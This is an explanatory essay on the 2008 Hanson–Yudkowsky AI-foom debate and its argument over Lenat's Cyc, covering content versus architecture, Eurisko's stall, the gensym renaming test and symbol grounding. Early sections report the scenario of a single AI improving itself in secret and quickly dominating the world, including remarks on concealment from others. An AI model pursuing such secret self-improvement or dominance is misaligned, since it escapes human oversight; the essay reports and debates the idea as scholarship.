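# Content or architecture: what Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky made of Cyc

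## What were Hanson and Yudkowsky arguing about, and how did Cyc come into it?

In November and December 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in blog posts about how the arrival of machine intelligence would go. Yudkowsky thought that a single AI would probably start improving itself and become far more capable than anything else in the world within weeks or even hours. Hanson thought this very unlikely. He expected that growth might be extremely rapid, but that a whole economy would share it. The exchange is now known as the AI-foom debate.

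Part of their argument concerned Cyc (pronounced like "psych"), a project that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began in 1984 to write human common sense into a computer by hand, one statement at a time. Yudkowsky thought Lenat was wasting his life on it, while Hanson thought it a reasonable bet. Behind that disagreement was the question of whether a mind is capable mostly because of the great mass of knowledge it has picked up or mostly because of the design that lets it pick that knowledge up. If knowledge matters most, one project will struggle to get far ahead of everyone else, because no small group can gather so much alone, whereas a few very good ideas might be enough to put it far ahead if design matters most.

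Hanson taught economics at George Mason University in Virginia and was a research associate of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. He had also trained in physics and philosophy and spent nine years as a computer researcher. Yudkowsky, who had no doctorate, worked for the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The *Timeline of the rationality community* dates the institute to July 2000. His main concern was what he called Friendly AI, meaning an AI whose values stay good however powerful it becomes.

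Hanson and Yudkowsky shared a blog, Overcoming Bias, about systematic errors in human thinking and how to correct for them. nameandnature (2008), a reader recommending it to friends that October, took it to be the blog of the Oxford institute and named Yudkowsky as one of its main contributors. A few dozen people wrote for it from November 2006 on, but most of the posts came from these two, according to Overcoming Bias' *About*. Yudkowsky left for a sister site, Less Wrong, early in 2009, so the debate was among the last things they did as co-bloggers. The debate posts, with many of their comments, are in Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*.

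### Fast, local, foom

Hanson opened on 12 November with an imaginary company, UberTool, which plans to use its tools to improve its tools, keep the gains to itself, and emerge only when it can dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working. The next day he offered a real case, Douglas Engelbart, whose team showed the public its first computer mouse in 1968. Engelbart had set out to build computer tools that would help people build better tools. He saw what was coming long before others did and had a skilled team, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson's explanation, on 15 November, was that a tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and that the small ones usually pile up across a big community of builders and users. He asked why a small team of AI minds should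 do any better. His defence of Cyc two weeks later has the same idea behind it.

By 18 November, it seemed to Hanson that he and Yudkowsky agreed that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century, and that few developments in history would matter as much. They disagreed most about the chance that one hand-coded AI would go, suddenly and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put it below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

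Yudkowsky defined his terms on 1 December. "Fast" meant a timescale of weeks or hours rather than years or decades. "Foom", the sound of something catching fire, meant that the AI becomes vastly smarter than anything else around and can produce in a short time technology that would take humans decades. "Local" meant that this happens in one system or project, which pulls away while the rest of the world stays roughly where it was. He remarked that most critics objected to "fast", but Hanson objected to "local". This was fair, since Hanson also expected rapid change. He guessed that the next great change in growth would bring an economy that doubles every week to month, but he expected the economy as a whole to grow this way.

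On 11 December Yudkowsky wrote that his argument would still hold if the foom took two years. Hanson replied that if such an AI became visible after one year, the world would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that earlier projects had kept secrets for two years.

A foom comes from recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves the algorithms it uses to make further improvements. To describe when this takes off, Yudkowsky borrowed the factor *k* from reactor physics. In a reactor, *k* is the number of new neutrons each neutron produces, and in an AI it is how much further improvement each unit of improvement produces. The process dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows if it is above 1.

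Yudkowsky's post of 25 November, "... Recursion, Magic", gives the example of an optimising compiler, a program that rewrites other programs so that they run faster. Suppose someone runs it on itself, it becomes 20% faster, and it can use the time saved to find a few more speed-ups. The second round brings the total gain to 24% and the third to 24.8%, and the total never passes 25%. Each round yields a fifth of the gain from the one before, so *k* is 0.2 and the compiler stalls almost at once. Yudkowsky granted that the arithmetic was unrealistically tidy. He then turned to one of Lenat's programs, which was more interesting and had also stalled.

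### From Eurisko to Cyc

Lenat had made his name with programs that discover things. AM, from his doctoral work in the 1970s, explored elementary mathematics by following heuristics, rules of thumb about which idea to look into next. It began with simple notions about sets and reached numbers and primes before it stopped making discoveries. Eurisko, its successor in the early 1980s, could also revise its own heuristics, including the ones it used for revising. For instance, it started with the advice to investigate extreme cases and moved on to investigating cases close to the extremes. It designed fleets for a science-fiction war game, Traveller, and became champion without having fought a human before. It also did some work on circuit design. But its changes to itself led to fewer and fewer further changes, even with Lenat removing the bad ones, and eventually he could not get it to improve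 any further.

Lenat concluded that such programs stopped producing new results because they knew so little. In 1983 he and the computer scientist Alan Kay organised a meeting at Stanford on the problem. There, they and several founders of the field, including Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy, estimated that giving a machine ordinary common sense would take between 1,000 and 3,000 person-years. The work began in July 1984 at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, a research consortium that two dozen large American companies had set up in response to Japan's AI programme. A separate company, Cycorp, has continued it since 1995.

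The plan had two stages. First, people would enter by hand the things that everyone knows and hardly anyone writes down, for example that people sleep at night, lie down to do it, and don't much like being woken. Then, once the machine held enough of this knowledge, it could learn by asking questions and by reading, since it would have the background that writers assume their readers have.

Cyc has two main parts. The *knowledge base* is the stored collection of statements. Each statement is an *assertion*, in a formal language, CycL, that looks a good deal like the programming language Lisp. The *inference engine* is the program that derives new statements from the stored ones. Here is a small example in simplified form, in which Tree17 is a made-up name for one particular tree:

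```
(isa    Tree17  Tree)          Tree17 is a tree.
(genls  Tree    Plant)         All trees are plants.
(genls  Plant   MortalThing)   All plants are things that die.
```

The relation *isa* puts an individual into a collection, and *genls* puts one collection inside another. Cyc also holds a rule that connects them, with question marks for the blanks:

```
(implies (and (isa ?OBJ ?SUBSET)
              (genls ?SUBSET ?SUPERSET))
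         (isa ?OBJ ?SUPERSET))
```

In English, the rule is that if a thing belongs to a collection, and that collection lies inside a larger one, the thing belongs to the larger one too. Suppose someone asks whether Tree17 will die. The inference engine fills the rule's blanks with Tree17, Tree and Plant and derives that Tree17 is a plant. It then applies the rule again with Tree17, Plant and MortalThing and derives that Tree17 is a thing that dies. The engine can answer yes even though nobody entered that answer, and it can print the two steps as its justification.

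Most of what Cyc holds is looser than this and true only by default. For example, Cyc can infer that a photograph captioned "Someone watching his daughter take her first step" shows a smiling adult, though the caption mentions neither a smile nor an adult. It does so from five pieces of common sense: parents love their children, a child's first step is a big accomplishment, people are happy when someone they love accomplishes something, happy people smile, and only adults have children. Lenat wanted Cyc to make this kind of inference. The doubts about Cyc also begin here, because the engine would go through exactly the same steps if every English word in the assertions were a string of random letters. Yudkowsky based a test on that fact.

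### Content and architecture

Hanson called what Lenat was collecting "content". He defined his terms only near the end of the debate, on 7 December, when he wrote that a system's content is its small modular features and its architecture is its most important, least modular features. A feature is modular if one can add, remove or swap it without disturbing the rest. The assertion that Paris is the capital of France is content in this sense, because anyone can add it to Cyc without having to change anything else.

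Cyc's language is closer to architecture than to content. "Every American has a mother" and "Every American has a president" have the same grammar but different logic, because the first allows a different mother for each American while the second means that they all share one president. The project started with roughly the simplest kind of record, in the form thing, relation, thing, which has trouble expressing this difference. By 1989 Cyc's engineers had moved to a much richer logic that could express it. Such a change affects every assertion in the system and the way the engine reasons with it.

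Hanson thought the definitions decided the question of locality. He asked readers to imagine many AI developers who work to common standards, share content, and improve their systems mostly by adding more of it. The AI industry might then grow very quickly, he wrote, but it is hard to imagine one project getting far ahead of the others quickly. For that to happen, architecture would have to be powerful, and someone would have to find a great many architectural insights in quick succession. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would make it about a million times as effective, and Hanson thought even that was nowhere near enough.

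### The exchange over Cyc

The argument over Cyc started with an aside in Yudkowsky's post of 25 November. He praised Eurisko as perhaps the most sophisticated self-improving AI yet, and described it as Lenat's work from "before he started wasting his life on Cyc". He thought Eurisko had failed because it lacked "insight", by which he meant abstract knowledge of how a space of possible solutions is structured, which lets humans avoid searching it piece by piece.

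Hanson objected in the comments. Lenat had his own theory about why Eurisko slowed down, which was why he pursued Cyc. Hanson found the theory quite plausible and thought Yudkowsky should at least explain what was wrong with it. Yudkowsky replied with only the titles of five of his earlier essays: "Artificial Addition", "The Nature of Logic", "Truly Part of You", "Words as Mental Paintbrush Handles" and "Detached Lever Fallacy".

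Hanson evidently read them, or reread them. On 1 December, in a post on Overcoming Bias titled "I Heart Cyc", he set out the whole exchange and summarized the five essays as three claims. The first was that AI researchers had wasted time on messy, improvised logics when cleaner probabilistic methods worked better. The second was that it is better to know how to generate particular facts from general principles than to receive the facts ready-made. The third was that a great deal of hidden machinery lies behind the words people use, so words alone are not enough. He doubted that Lenat's team would dispute any of this. He then defended Lenat's plan and argued that if architecture is overrated, a foom that depends on architecture is less plausible. He did not take Cyc as a sign that human-level AI was near, because it seemed to hold only a small fraction of common sense so far.

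Yudkowsky's first comment on this began "You heart *what*?" and called nearly everything in Cyc fake knowledge. He and Hanson then had two exchanges, about conversation and about chimpanzees, and neither conceded. They kept returning to the point over the next ten days, as the posts in Hanson and Yudkowsky show.

| Date | Author | Post | What he added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 December | Yudkowsky | Recursive Self-Improvement | Programming "knowledge" into a machine that lacks the brain's hidden algorithms produces research papers and no intelligence. |
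| 2 December | Yudkowsky | Hard Takeoff | He would not fear Cyc even on a computer the size of the Moon. |
| 3 December | Yudkowsky | Permitted Possibilities and Locality | AIs of different design can hardly trade what they have learned, and nobody buys such content off the shelf. |
| 6 December | Hanson | Shared AI Wins | Cyc was a response to researchers' neglect of sharing. Raw data plus the right architecture will not yield human-level AI. |
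| 7 December | Yudkowsky | Artificial Mysterious Intelligence | Loading in masses of common-sense facts is one of five ways to hope for AI without understanding intelligence. |
| 7 December | Hanson | Wrapping Up | He defined content and architecture, and complained of effort spent on architecture in systems "starved for content". |
| 8 December | Yudkowsky | True Sources of Disagreement | Hanson's liking for Cyc implies that the two have extremely different pictures of how intelligence works. |
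| 9 December | Hanson | Two Visions of Heritage | What the past hands down, from cells to industry, is mostly content that accumulates steadily. |
| 10 December | Hanson | What Core Argument? | Flaws in the human brain do not reveal how much of a mind is architecture and how much is content. |
| 11 December | Yudkowsky | What I Think, If Not Why | Intelligence is being able to learn many things, and is especially not a recording of parsed sentences in the manner of Cyc. |

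During these ten days the two also began to use their words differently. In a comment on 6 December Hanson explained that by information he meant any content that helps a mind focus its attention well, including a baby's inborn sense of which patterns to expect, rather than direct facts such as the capital of France. On 11 December Yudkowsky classed something very similar, knowing to look for cause and effect in one's surroundings, as architecture. Some of the quarrel is therefore about labels, and a reader judging who was right about "content" has to check whose definition is in use. The disagreement about Cyc was not just about labels, though, because its assertions were content by either man's usage. Hanson thought that serious AI projects would want to import them, while Yudkowsky thought there was almost nothing in them to import.

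## Why did Hanson think Cyc was underrated?

Hanson's defence of Cyc starts from the lesson Lenat took from Eurisko, which Hanson summarised as "architecture is overrated". Lenat therefore wanted people to enter knowledge by hand first. On this view, earlier researchers never gathered enough knowledge because they were too comfortable starting every project from scratch, when they needed to join forces and build larger knowledge bases. Hanson thought this reasonable. He also thought Yudkowsky had a special reason to take it seriously, because if Eurisko was the best self-improving AI anyone had built, Lenat's lesson from it deserved some attention.

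Hanson covered Lenat's reasoning in only a few sentences. Lenat had taken years to work it out and changed his mind twice in the process.

### Three explanations for two failures

AM, Lenat's first discovery program, began with about a hundred simple mathematical concepts, a few hundred heuristics (rules of thumb) and no particular goal. When it moved from sets into arithmetic, it needed heuristics suited to arithmetic but had no way to create them. In *EURISKO* (1983), Lenat attributed AM's failure to its inability to discover new heuristics. The obvious remedy was to have the program explore heuristics with the same methods it had used on mathematics.

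That turned out to be harder than it looked, and in 1984 Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, explained why. AM made new concepts by making small changes to old ones, and it stored each concept as a short program in Lisp. Here, in English, is roughly how such a program tests whether two lists are the same:

```
Lists A and B are the same if both are empty, or if
   (1) A and B have the same first item, and
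   (2) the rest of A and the rest of B are the same.
```

Cutting line (1) leaves a test of whether the lists are equally long, which is close to the idea of number. Cutting line (2) leaves a test of whether they begin with the same item, which is not very useful. One useful result out of two is a very high rate for blind editing. Lenat and Brown thought rates like this explained AM's success. In their view, Lisp fits mathematics so closely that a small change to a useful function often gives another useful function.

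Heuristics written in Lisp did not behave this way. A phrase such as "not very often" stood for code with a lot of judgement built into it. When the program edited a heuristic, the result was almost always useless or worse. So Lenat gave Eurisko a new language for its heuristics, in which small changes would make sense again.

Eurisko ran for several thousand hours of computer time on half a dozen subjects, and it stalled too. By 1987 Lenat had a third explanation, which he and the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum gave in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*. They thought the programs' methods had probably been adequate but that the programs had started with too little knowledge, like a campfire that dies because it is too small and too far from the trees to start a blaze. They had expected to run short of computing time, and had hoped to find that the program needed to learn new representations,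 but they decided that it needed a large part of what everybody knows before it began.

### Why a system that knows little learns slowly

This last explanation depends on a claim about how learning works. In *When Will Machines Learn?*, Lenat (1989) held that most learning happens "at the fringe of what we already know". He thought people learn something new by finding something similar that they already know and noting the differences.

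*CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985), the project's founding paper, gives the example of a system that has matched medicine with warfare, so that bacteria correspond to enemy soldiers and drugs to weapons. If the system also held a rule about sending infiltrators to undermine an enemy from within, it could find that medicine had no counterpart, propose one, and fill in most of the details itself. A system with only medical knowledge could not make that suggestion. Since each comparison takes two things, the opportunities grow with the square of the number of entries. A thousand entries allow up to a million one-step inferences from pairs, and a million entries allow up to a trillion.

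Lenat and colleagues also expected a large knowledge base to make data entry easier. Someone adding a new item could copy the most similar existing one and edit it, and a bigger collection would offer a closer match. Four years later Lenat reported that each new fact was taking less and less work to enter.

Lenat and Feigenbaum's best evidence for the general power of knowledge was Dendral, a 1960s program that Feigenbaum had helped to build. It worked out the structure of a molecule from laboratory measurements. Given the formula C20H43N, it had to find which arrangement of the atoms fitted the data. The constraints of three-dimensional space alone left 42,867,912 candidates. Rules about how many bonds each atom can form cut this to 14,715,814, and rules for interpreting mass spectrum measurements cut it to 1,284,792. Basic chemistry removed some 200,000 more, and rules for interpreting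 nuclear magnetic resonance measurements left one. A computer that checked every candidate would have had to be about 43 million times faster to keep up.

This is good evidence that knowledge can replace a great deal of searching. It is weaker evidence for Cyc, because Dendral's knowledge covered one narrow subject and the program did not use it to learn anything. Lenat and Feigenbaum admitted they had less hard evidence for the value of breadth than for expertise within a field.

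Their plan came from comparing the speeds of three ways to add knowledge to a system. People enter knowledge by hand at a roughly constant speed, however much the system knows. Reading gets faster as the system learns more. Discovery does too, but it is slower than reading until the system reaches the limits of human knowledge. So the system should switch from hand entry to reading once reading is faster, and then to discovery once there is nothing more to read.

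They thought the first stage was affordable. Marvin Minsky had guessed that a person lays down about four long-term memories an hour, or 800,000 over the roughly 200,000 hours from birth to age 21. Two other estimates also came out near a million. At that size the job would take about two person-centuries, $50 million and a decade, far less than the Stanford meeting had estimated. In 1989 Lenat predicted, only half seriously, that machines would start to learn on 1 September 1994.

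Babies seem to contradict this theory, since they appear to know nothing and yet learn a great deal. Lenat and Feigenbaum answered that evolution has given babies brains "whose architecture is well suited to learning many of the simple facts" about the world, along with senses that filter the data first. Two years later, Lenat described copying all this as a possible route to AI. Researchers would work out every instinct and predisposition that evolution had built in, put them into a body, and send the result to kindergarten. He preferred to "prime the pump" with knowledge entered by hand.

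So Lenat accepted that architecture matters a lot in human minds, but he was betting that a big enough store of facts could substitute for it. Hanson's phrase "architecture is overrated" makes that bet sound safer than it was.

### Empty AIR

Hanson added a passage to his post from a 1993 article in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*, in which Lenat and his colleague Ramanathan Guha answered reviews of their book on Cyc that appeared in the same issue. Guha and Lenat described Cyc as an engineering effort to build a shared resource that many programs could draw on. If the project had a central assumption, they wrote, it was that content is the bottleneck for AI. Researchers could get only so far with "empty AIR", their pun for architecture, implementation and representation, and sooner or later someone would have to "bite the Content bullet". They said they had built and refined code only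 when some piece of knowledge would not fit the existing system.

Hanson thought this passage showed a team with its priorities right, but it also supports a less favorable reading. Guha and Lenat said that the content kept forcing them to change the representation language, which is close to architecture. If the facts a system can hold depend on its language, the language has to be right before the facts are worth much.

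Hanson's position was milder than Lenat's, since he needed only the claim that knowledge is scarcer than good design. Lenat and Feigenbaum's "Knowledge is All There Is" hypothesis held that intelligent behaviour needs no sophisticated, undiscovered method of control. They argued that strategies for reasoning are themselves knowledge, which a standard program can apply. They dismissed colleagues who were looking for the "Maxwell's Equations of Thought", a few elegant laws from which intelligence would follow.

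He also conceded a good deal about Cyc itself. As Hanson and Yudkowsky record, he listed the complaints people had made:

- its representations were too much like logic and language;
- its builders had worked from doubtful model cases, such as encyclopedia articles;
- it answered questions and did not act;
- its builders kept rebuilding it when they could have maintained the older versions;
- it was private, when its builders could have published everything.

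The complaint about representations had some substance. For its first five years the project relied on frames, which are records with named slots to fill in. Deniz Yuret notes in *Representation* that most reviewers of the Cyc book saw little justification for this beyond questionable claims about efficiency. Hanson's reply to such complaints was that any large project would provoke them, that its builders "had to start somewhere", and that none of the choices was obviously a serious mistake. He thought the resulting knowledge base "truly spectacular" in its size, scope and integration, but wrote that it "gives little cause for optimism" about human-level AI any time soon.

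Hanson allowed that other architectures might work better than Cyc's. But he predicted that if knowing a lot is anywhere near as important as Lenat thought, serious AI projects would want to import Cyc's knowledge and translate it into their own representations, because no other source came close to it. In that case, he asked, how could Cyc be such a waste? His argument separates the value of the knowledge from the value of the architecture. Lenat could be wrong about logic, frames and the rest of the design and still have collected knowledge that those projects would want.

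Hardly any outside project imported Cyc, but this counts against Hanson only given his other assumptions. Knowledge might matter as much as Lenat thought and still be hard to translate from one system to another, or be easier to get somewhere else. One reader of Hanson's post wondered whether an AI might skip databases like Cyc and go straight to Wikipedia and scanned books. Hanson thought that AIs able to use Cyc should be feasible well before AIs able to use ordinary human writing. His prediction that other projects would import Cyc depends heavily on that order, which a commenter replied he could not take for granted.

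Hanson also found it hard to see how a system that only draws conclusions and asks questions could be dangerous, even if it knew a lot. He counted Lenat's lesson specifically against "architecture-based" fooms. Lenat expected learning to speed up sharply once a system knew enough, and a foom of that kind would be compatible with everything Lenat believed about content.

### Is a builder a good judge of why his program failed?

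Much of this relies on Lenat's authority, and there had been a good objection to relying on it for more than twenty years. In October 1987, soon after Lenat and Feigenbaum's paper, the computer scientist Tom Dietterich sent a message titled *Lenat's AM program* to an AI mailing list. Dietterich (1987) pointed out that Lenat had by then explained AM in three different ways, and that nobody had rigorously tested any of the explanations. He complained that after more than ten years the field still did not know why AM had worked.

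Dietterich was testing a rival explanation at the time. On his account, AM succeeded because the operations it used to build new concepts led into a region crowded with interesting mathematics, where almost any search would have found something. The heuristics, the Lisp representation and knowledge of the world would not have mattered. He had a little evidence for this from Weimin Shen, a student at Carnegie Mellon University, who had written a set of operators that rediscovered addition, multiplication, square roots, logarithms and more by brute force. If Dietterich was right, one would expect AM to stop making discoveries once it left the crowded region, so its stopping is not evidence about common sense.

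In *Discovery Systems*, Ken Haase (1987), who built a successor to AM and Eurisko at MIT, traced much of the problem to a requirement he called closure, that whatever concepts a program forms must be usable as raw material for forming more. This is a constraint on design, and a program could violate it however many facts it held. Yudkowsky offered yet another diagnosis, that Eurisko lacked insight. Lenat also had an interest in the outcome, because he had been running Cyc for three years when he published his third explanation.

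The best reply is that Lenat acted on his diagnoses. When he thought AM had failed because it lacked new heuristics, he built Eurisko, a program that could create them. When he thought Lisp was the obstacle, he designed another language. He inspected Eurisko's results day after day and removed the bad heuristics, so he had seen what went wrong. Haase, who disagreed with him, remarked that such follow-up was somewhat novel, since AI researchers usually dropped a project after it had briefly attracted attention. Lenat also gave up a celebrated line of work for many years of data entry, which is hard to explain unless he believed what he was saying.

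I expect most readers will find this reason enough for Yudkowsky to "consider seriously" the lesson Lenat thought he had learned, which is what Hanson literally asked. It does not show that the lesson is true. Lenat's experiments counted against his first two explanations, but they did not favour the third over Haase's, Dietterich's or Yudkowsky's. Lenat also had not withdrawn his and Brown's finding about Lisp, that representation matters a great deal, which supports the case for architecture. He later learned that a better representation was not enough. To show that missing knowledge was the cause, someone would have had to give Eurisko a large body of common sense, leave its methods alone, and see whether it kept going.

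### Cities and minds

Hanson had his own reasons for siding with Lenat, which came from economics and would have held even if Lenat was wrong about Eurisko. They also shaped his account of Engelbart, whose team he thought had lacked the many small insights that good tools need. He doubted that travelling through time to see a demonstration of modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because seeing the main ideas would not have given him the small ones.

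On 16 November 2008 Hanson made this point more generally, in a list of factors that determine how far the best competitor in an industry gets ahead of the rest. One was "lumpy design". The gap between the best and the average is wider when a product's quality depends more on a few crucial choices and less on many small ones. After a quarrel over the post's wording, Yudkowsky agreed with every factor on the list. So they agreed on what would let one AI project pull away, but disagreed about how lumpy the design of a mind is. If it is not lumpy at all, AI should look like Cyc, with its great mass of small assertions.

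In February 2010, more than a year after the main debate, Hanson gave a better illustration of his view in "Is the City-ularity Near?". He noted that land in and around New York was worth about $5.5 trillion in 2002. The value comes from how the city is organised, with people paying to be near other people, and nobody understands very well why it works. Hanson imagined brilliant theorists discovering a deep mathematical theory of cities and using it to build a perfect city on cheap land. Everyone moves there, and the theorists spend the proceeds on better theories and better cities until they can afford to conquer the world. Hanson wrote that nobody worries about this because nobody believes in a theory of cities that would come in one flash. Making a city work is mostly a matter of "getting lots of details right". He thought the same of minds, which he described as vast structures whose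 parts depend on each other as a city's inhabitants do, and which improve best gradually.

The comparison expresses his view well, but an opponent could deny that minds are like cities, and Yudkowsky had already given a reason to. In "Recursive Self-Improvement", posted on the same day as "I Heart Cyc", he pointed out that the human brain is only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, and that building one does not seem to take a thousand times as many genes as building a chimpanzee's. Yet humans can make vastly more than chimpanzees can. A fairly small change in design seems to have had a very large effect, and nothing similar happens with cities.

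The city comparison is also hard to reconcile with Hanson's defence of Cyc, because content as he defined it is modular and the parts of a city are not. The value of New York's subway depends on where the offices are, and the same subway would be useless in Phoenix. If the parts of a mind depend on each other as intricately as he said in 2010, then redesigning a mind all at once is hopeless, as he wanted to show. But then moving a large body of knowledge from Cyc into a mind of a different design would also be very hard, and his prediction about importing content assumes it would be fairly easy.

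## Why did Yudkowsky call Cyc's knowledge fake?

In predicting that other projects would import Cyc's knowledge, Hanson assumed that Cyc had some. Yudkowsky denied this in his first comment on "I Heart Cyc". He wrote that being able to repeat English statements isn't knowledge even in a person, let alone in a program that has turned the words into symbols and arranged them in trees. He proposed testing any supposed AI by replacing all its English names with random symbols and seeing what it can still do.

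### The renaming test

Programmers call such a symbol a *gensym*, after the Lisp function that makes up a new name, such as G1073. The test goes back to the AI researcher Drew McDermott, who published a paper in 1976 making fun of his field's bad habits, including his own. *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, a blog post by Jocelyn Paine (2009) that borrows the paper's title, describes one of these habits, "wishful mnemonics". Programmers name a piece of code "understand" because they would like it to understand, then take the name as a sign that it does. McDermott advised replacing a few key names with gensyms and seeing whether one still admired the program. For example, "happiness is a state of mind" becomes IS-A(HAPPINESS, G1073), which looks much less impressive.

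McDermott put his question to the programmer. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Truly Part Of You*, asked whether an onlooker could work out if G1071(G1072, G1073) had been about hamburgers, apples or happiness. A year later, in the argument over Cyc, he asked what the program could still do with its symbols renamed this way. A program might do well on one of Yudkowsky's two questions and badly on the other, and some of the replies to him answer only one.

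Here is the tree example from earlier, with a gensym in place of every label:

```
(G01  G04  G05)
(G02  G05  G06)
(G02  G06  G07)

(implies (and (G01 ?A ?B)
              (G02 ?B ?C))
         (G01 ?A ?C))
```

The words *implies* and *and* can stay, because they tell the inference engine what to do. If someone asks whether (G01 G04 G07) is true, which used to mean "Is Tree17 a thing that dies?", the engine takes the same two steps as before, through (G01 G04 G06), and answers yes. It can also report that G04 belongs to three collections. If someone adds a rule that nothing belongs to both G07 and G08, and G04 is then put into G08, the engine can detect the contradiction.

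The program has therefore lost nothing in the renaming, but a reader can no longer tell that the answer is about a tree. Even before the renaming, the program could not have picked out a tree in a photograph. Yudkowsky objected that the reader had been supplying all the knowledge about trees.

Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was his example of a program that passes. If someone renames the knight G2044, the program still has the rule for how G2044 moves, still searches millions of positions, and still wins. A chess knight is just a piece that moves and captures in a certain way, and Deep Blue has the rules for both. Its operators did need to know which symbol stood for which square so they could make its moves on a real board, but that takes only a short list, which an observer could reconstruct from a few games. By contrast, there is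 far more to a tree than its place in three collections.

Yudkowsky thought a little of Cyc's knowledge might be real. If Cyc could count, it might really understand the word "four", since a program can count to four whatever the number is called. It could perhaps also check some simple sets of axioms for consistency, though nothing as rich as the standard axioms for the whole numbers. He called the rest "bogus", but he did not quite mean that it was useless. He allowed that Cyc might make an interesting startup as a search engine, though he wouldn't invest in it. A picture editor who asked for smiling adults could get a photo captioned as a father watching his daughter's first step. That would be useful because the editor and the caption writer both know what smiling is.

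Hanson replied that conversation is a kind of action. He argued that if every word Yudkowsky spoke or heard were replaced with a new random symbol, Yudkowsky could no longer converse with anyone, so the test is a terrible way to measure the knowledge that makes conversation possible. Hanson granted that conversation is a limited ability and that a system that can also act in other ways knows more.

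This reply changes what gets scrambled. Hanson scrambled the words that pass between a speaker and everyone else. Deep Blue would fail that test too, because it would lose every game if someone scrambled the moves going in and out. But Cyc might answer questions just as before if the engineers scrambled its internal symbols and left alone whatever it uses to turn them into English. On Yudkowsky's view, that link to English only connects symbols with more words, and a human still has to know what the words are about.

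A person who lost every word could still recognise friends, cook dinner and stay out of traffic, and could learn the new words from people who pointed at things. Cyc would have only its counting left if it lost its words. Hanson's reply is still a fair defence of a smaller claim, that one should judge a program built to answer questions by how well it answers them.

### Could anyone work the names out again?

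In *Truly Part Of You* Yudkowsky wrote that if you delete the suggestive English names, "they don't grow back". A commenter on Hanson's post thought that in a large enough system they might, borrowing the idea of *unicity distance* from cryptography. This is how long a coded message has to be before only one reading fits it. For example, a cipher that swaps each letter of the alphabet for another has 26! possible keys, or about 2^88. Because English is so predictable, each letter of the message rules out roughly eight in nine of the remaining keys, so after about 28 letters only one key is likely to fit.

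A large body of statements might also have only one reading that fits, even with its words replaced by arbitrary symbols. "The cat is on the mat" becomes "the G1757 is in relation G1758 to the G1759", which could just as well mean that the dog is under the sofa. But a large system will mention G1757 more than once. If it also describes the shape of a cat's pupils, that rules out dogs, and further statements can pin down "pupil" and "eye". Finding the right reading might take an enormous amount of computing, but the commenter thought it could exist whether or not anyone found it. The commenter did not know whether Cyc held facts of this kind, and expected a symbol that appears only a few times to stay ambiguous.

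The renamed tree example is too short to have only one reading. It also fits a poodle named Rex, given that all poodles are dogs and all dogs are animals. Cyc had far more than four assertions, so the commenter may well have been right that an informed outsider could decode much of it. If so, Yudkowsky's remark about names holds for single statements but not for large collections.

This helps Cyc itself less, for a reason the psychologist Stevan Harnad had already given in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). He asked readers to imagine learning Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in other Chinese words. Each entry leads to more symbols, and the learner never finds out what any of them means. Codebreakers do manage something like this with dead languages, but only because they already have a first language and experience of the world. Someone learning Chinese as a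 *first* language from the dictionary would have neither, and Harnad thought a purely symbolic model of the mind was in much the same position.

The commenter's argument works only if the codebreaker already knows about cats. It shows that Cyc's assertions could carry information to a reader who knows the world. This helps Hanson somewhat, because the AI projects that he expected to import Cyc might be readers of that kind. However, an AI that knew enough to decode Cyc would have less need of it. Researchers have since pursued a related idea, trying to match up the concepts of separately trained models.

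Harnad asked how symbols can mean something to the system that uses them, when they seem to borrow their meaning from the people who read them. He proposed building meaning up from the senses. A system would first form copies of what reaches its senses, then learn the features that reliably separate, say, horses from everything that might look like a horse. "Horse" would be the name of that learned category. By combining such names, the system could learn "zebra" from the description "a horse with stripes" without having seen one. Some defenders of symbolic AI held that a symbol system gets its meaning from being connected to the world in the right way. Harnad thought that making this connection was nearly the whole problem of explaining thought, so plugging a camera into Cyc would not be enough.

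Harnad and Yudkowsky agree about most of Cyc but probably not about Deep Blue. Harnad counted chess among the skills that look symbolic, and Deep Blue cannot see a chessboard, so by his standard its symbols seem to get their meaning from its users, just as Cyc's do. Deep Blue passes Yudkowsky's renaming test because it wins at chess. The test therefore measures ability, and a program with no senses can pass it if it has all it needs for its task. Researchers still debate the grounding problem. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) notes that Harnad applied it only to symbolic AI, while *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) extends it to text, on the grounds that written words are just as cut off from the world as other symbols.

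### Levers without machinery

Two of the essays Yudkowsky had listed for Hanson are about what a word does in a human head. *Detached Lever Fallacy*, from July 2008, retells an episode of an old science-fiction series in which the heroes capture an alien ship that can pass straight through asteroids. Their captain pries a lever off its bridge and takes it back to his own ship, which can then do the same. Yudkowsky thought AI researchers were making the captain's mistake when they wrote (apple is-a fruit). Readers of the word "apple" have held, sliced and eaten apples, and their brains store all this in ways nobody fully understands. The word sets off this machinery as a lever would, and a program that has only the word lacks the machinery.

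In *Words as Mental Paintbrush Handles*, from March 2008, he asked readers to imagine a hotel with triangular lightbulbs. He first saw a pyramid with sharp edges, then one with smooth edges, then a glowing tube bent into a triangle, all before he had thought anything in words. The word "apple" takes up five bytes and a picture of an apple takes far more, so the picture cannot come from the word. He compared words to pointers, which in programming are values that hold only a location in memory. In one experiment he mentioned, people judge whether two objects would match if one were rotated. They take longer the further it has to be rotated, as one would expect if they rotate a picture in their heads rather than check a list of features.

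Mental pictures may not be essential, though. One reader of the essay had known a California chess champion who said he could not visualise anything. He played blindfold chess by remembering statements, such as that a piece on g5 attacks e7 along the diagonal. This is only an anecdote, and the champion could recognise a chessboard, but he seems to have used statements where most people would expect to need a picture.

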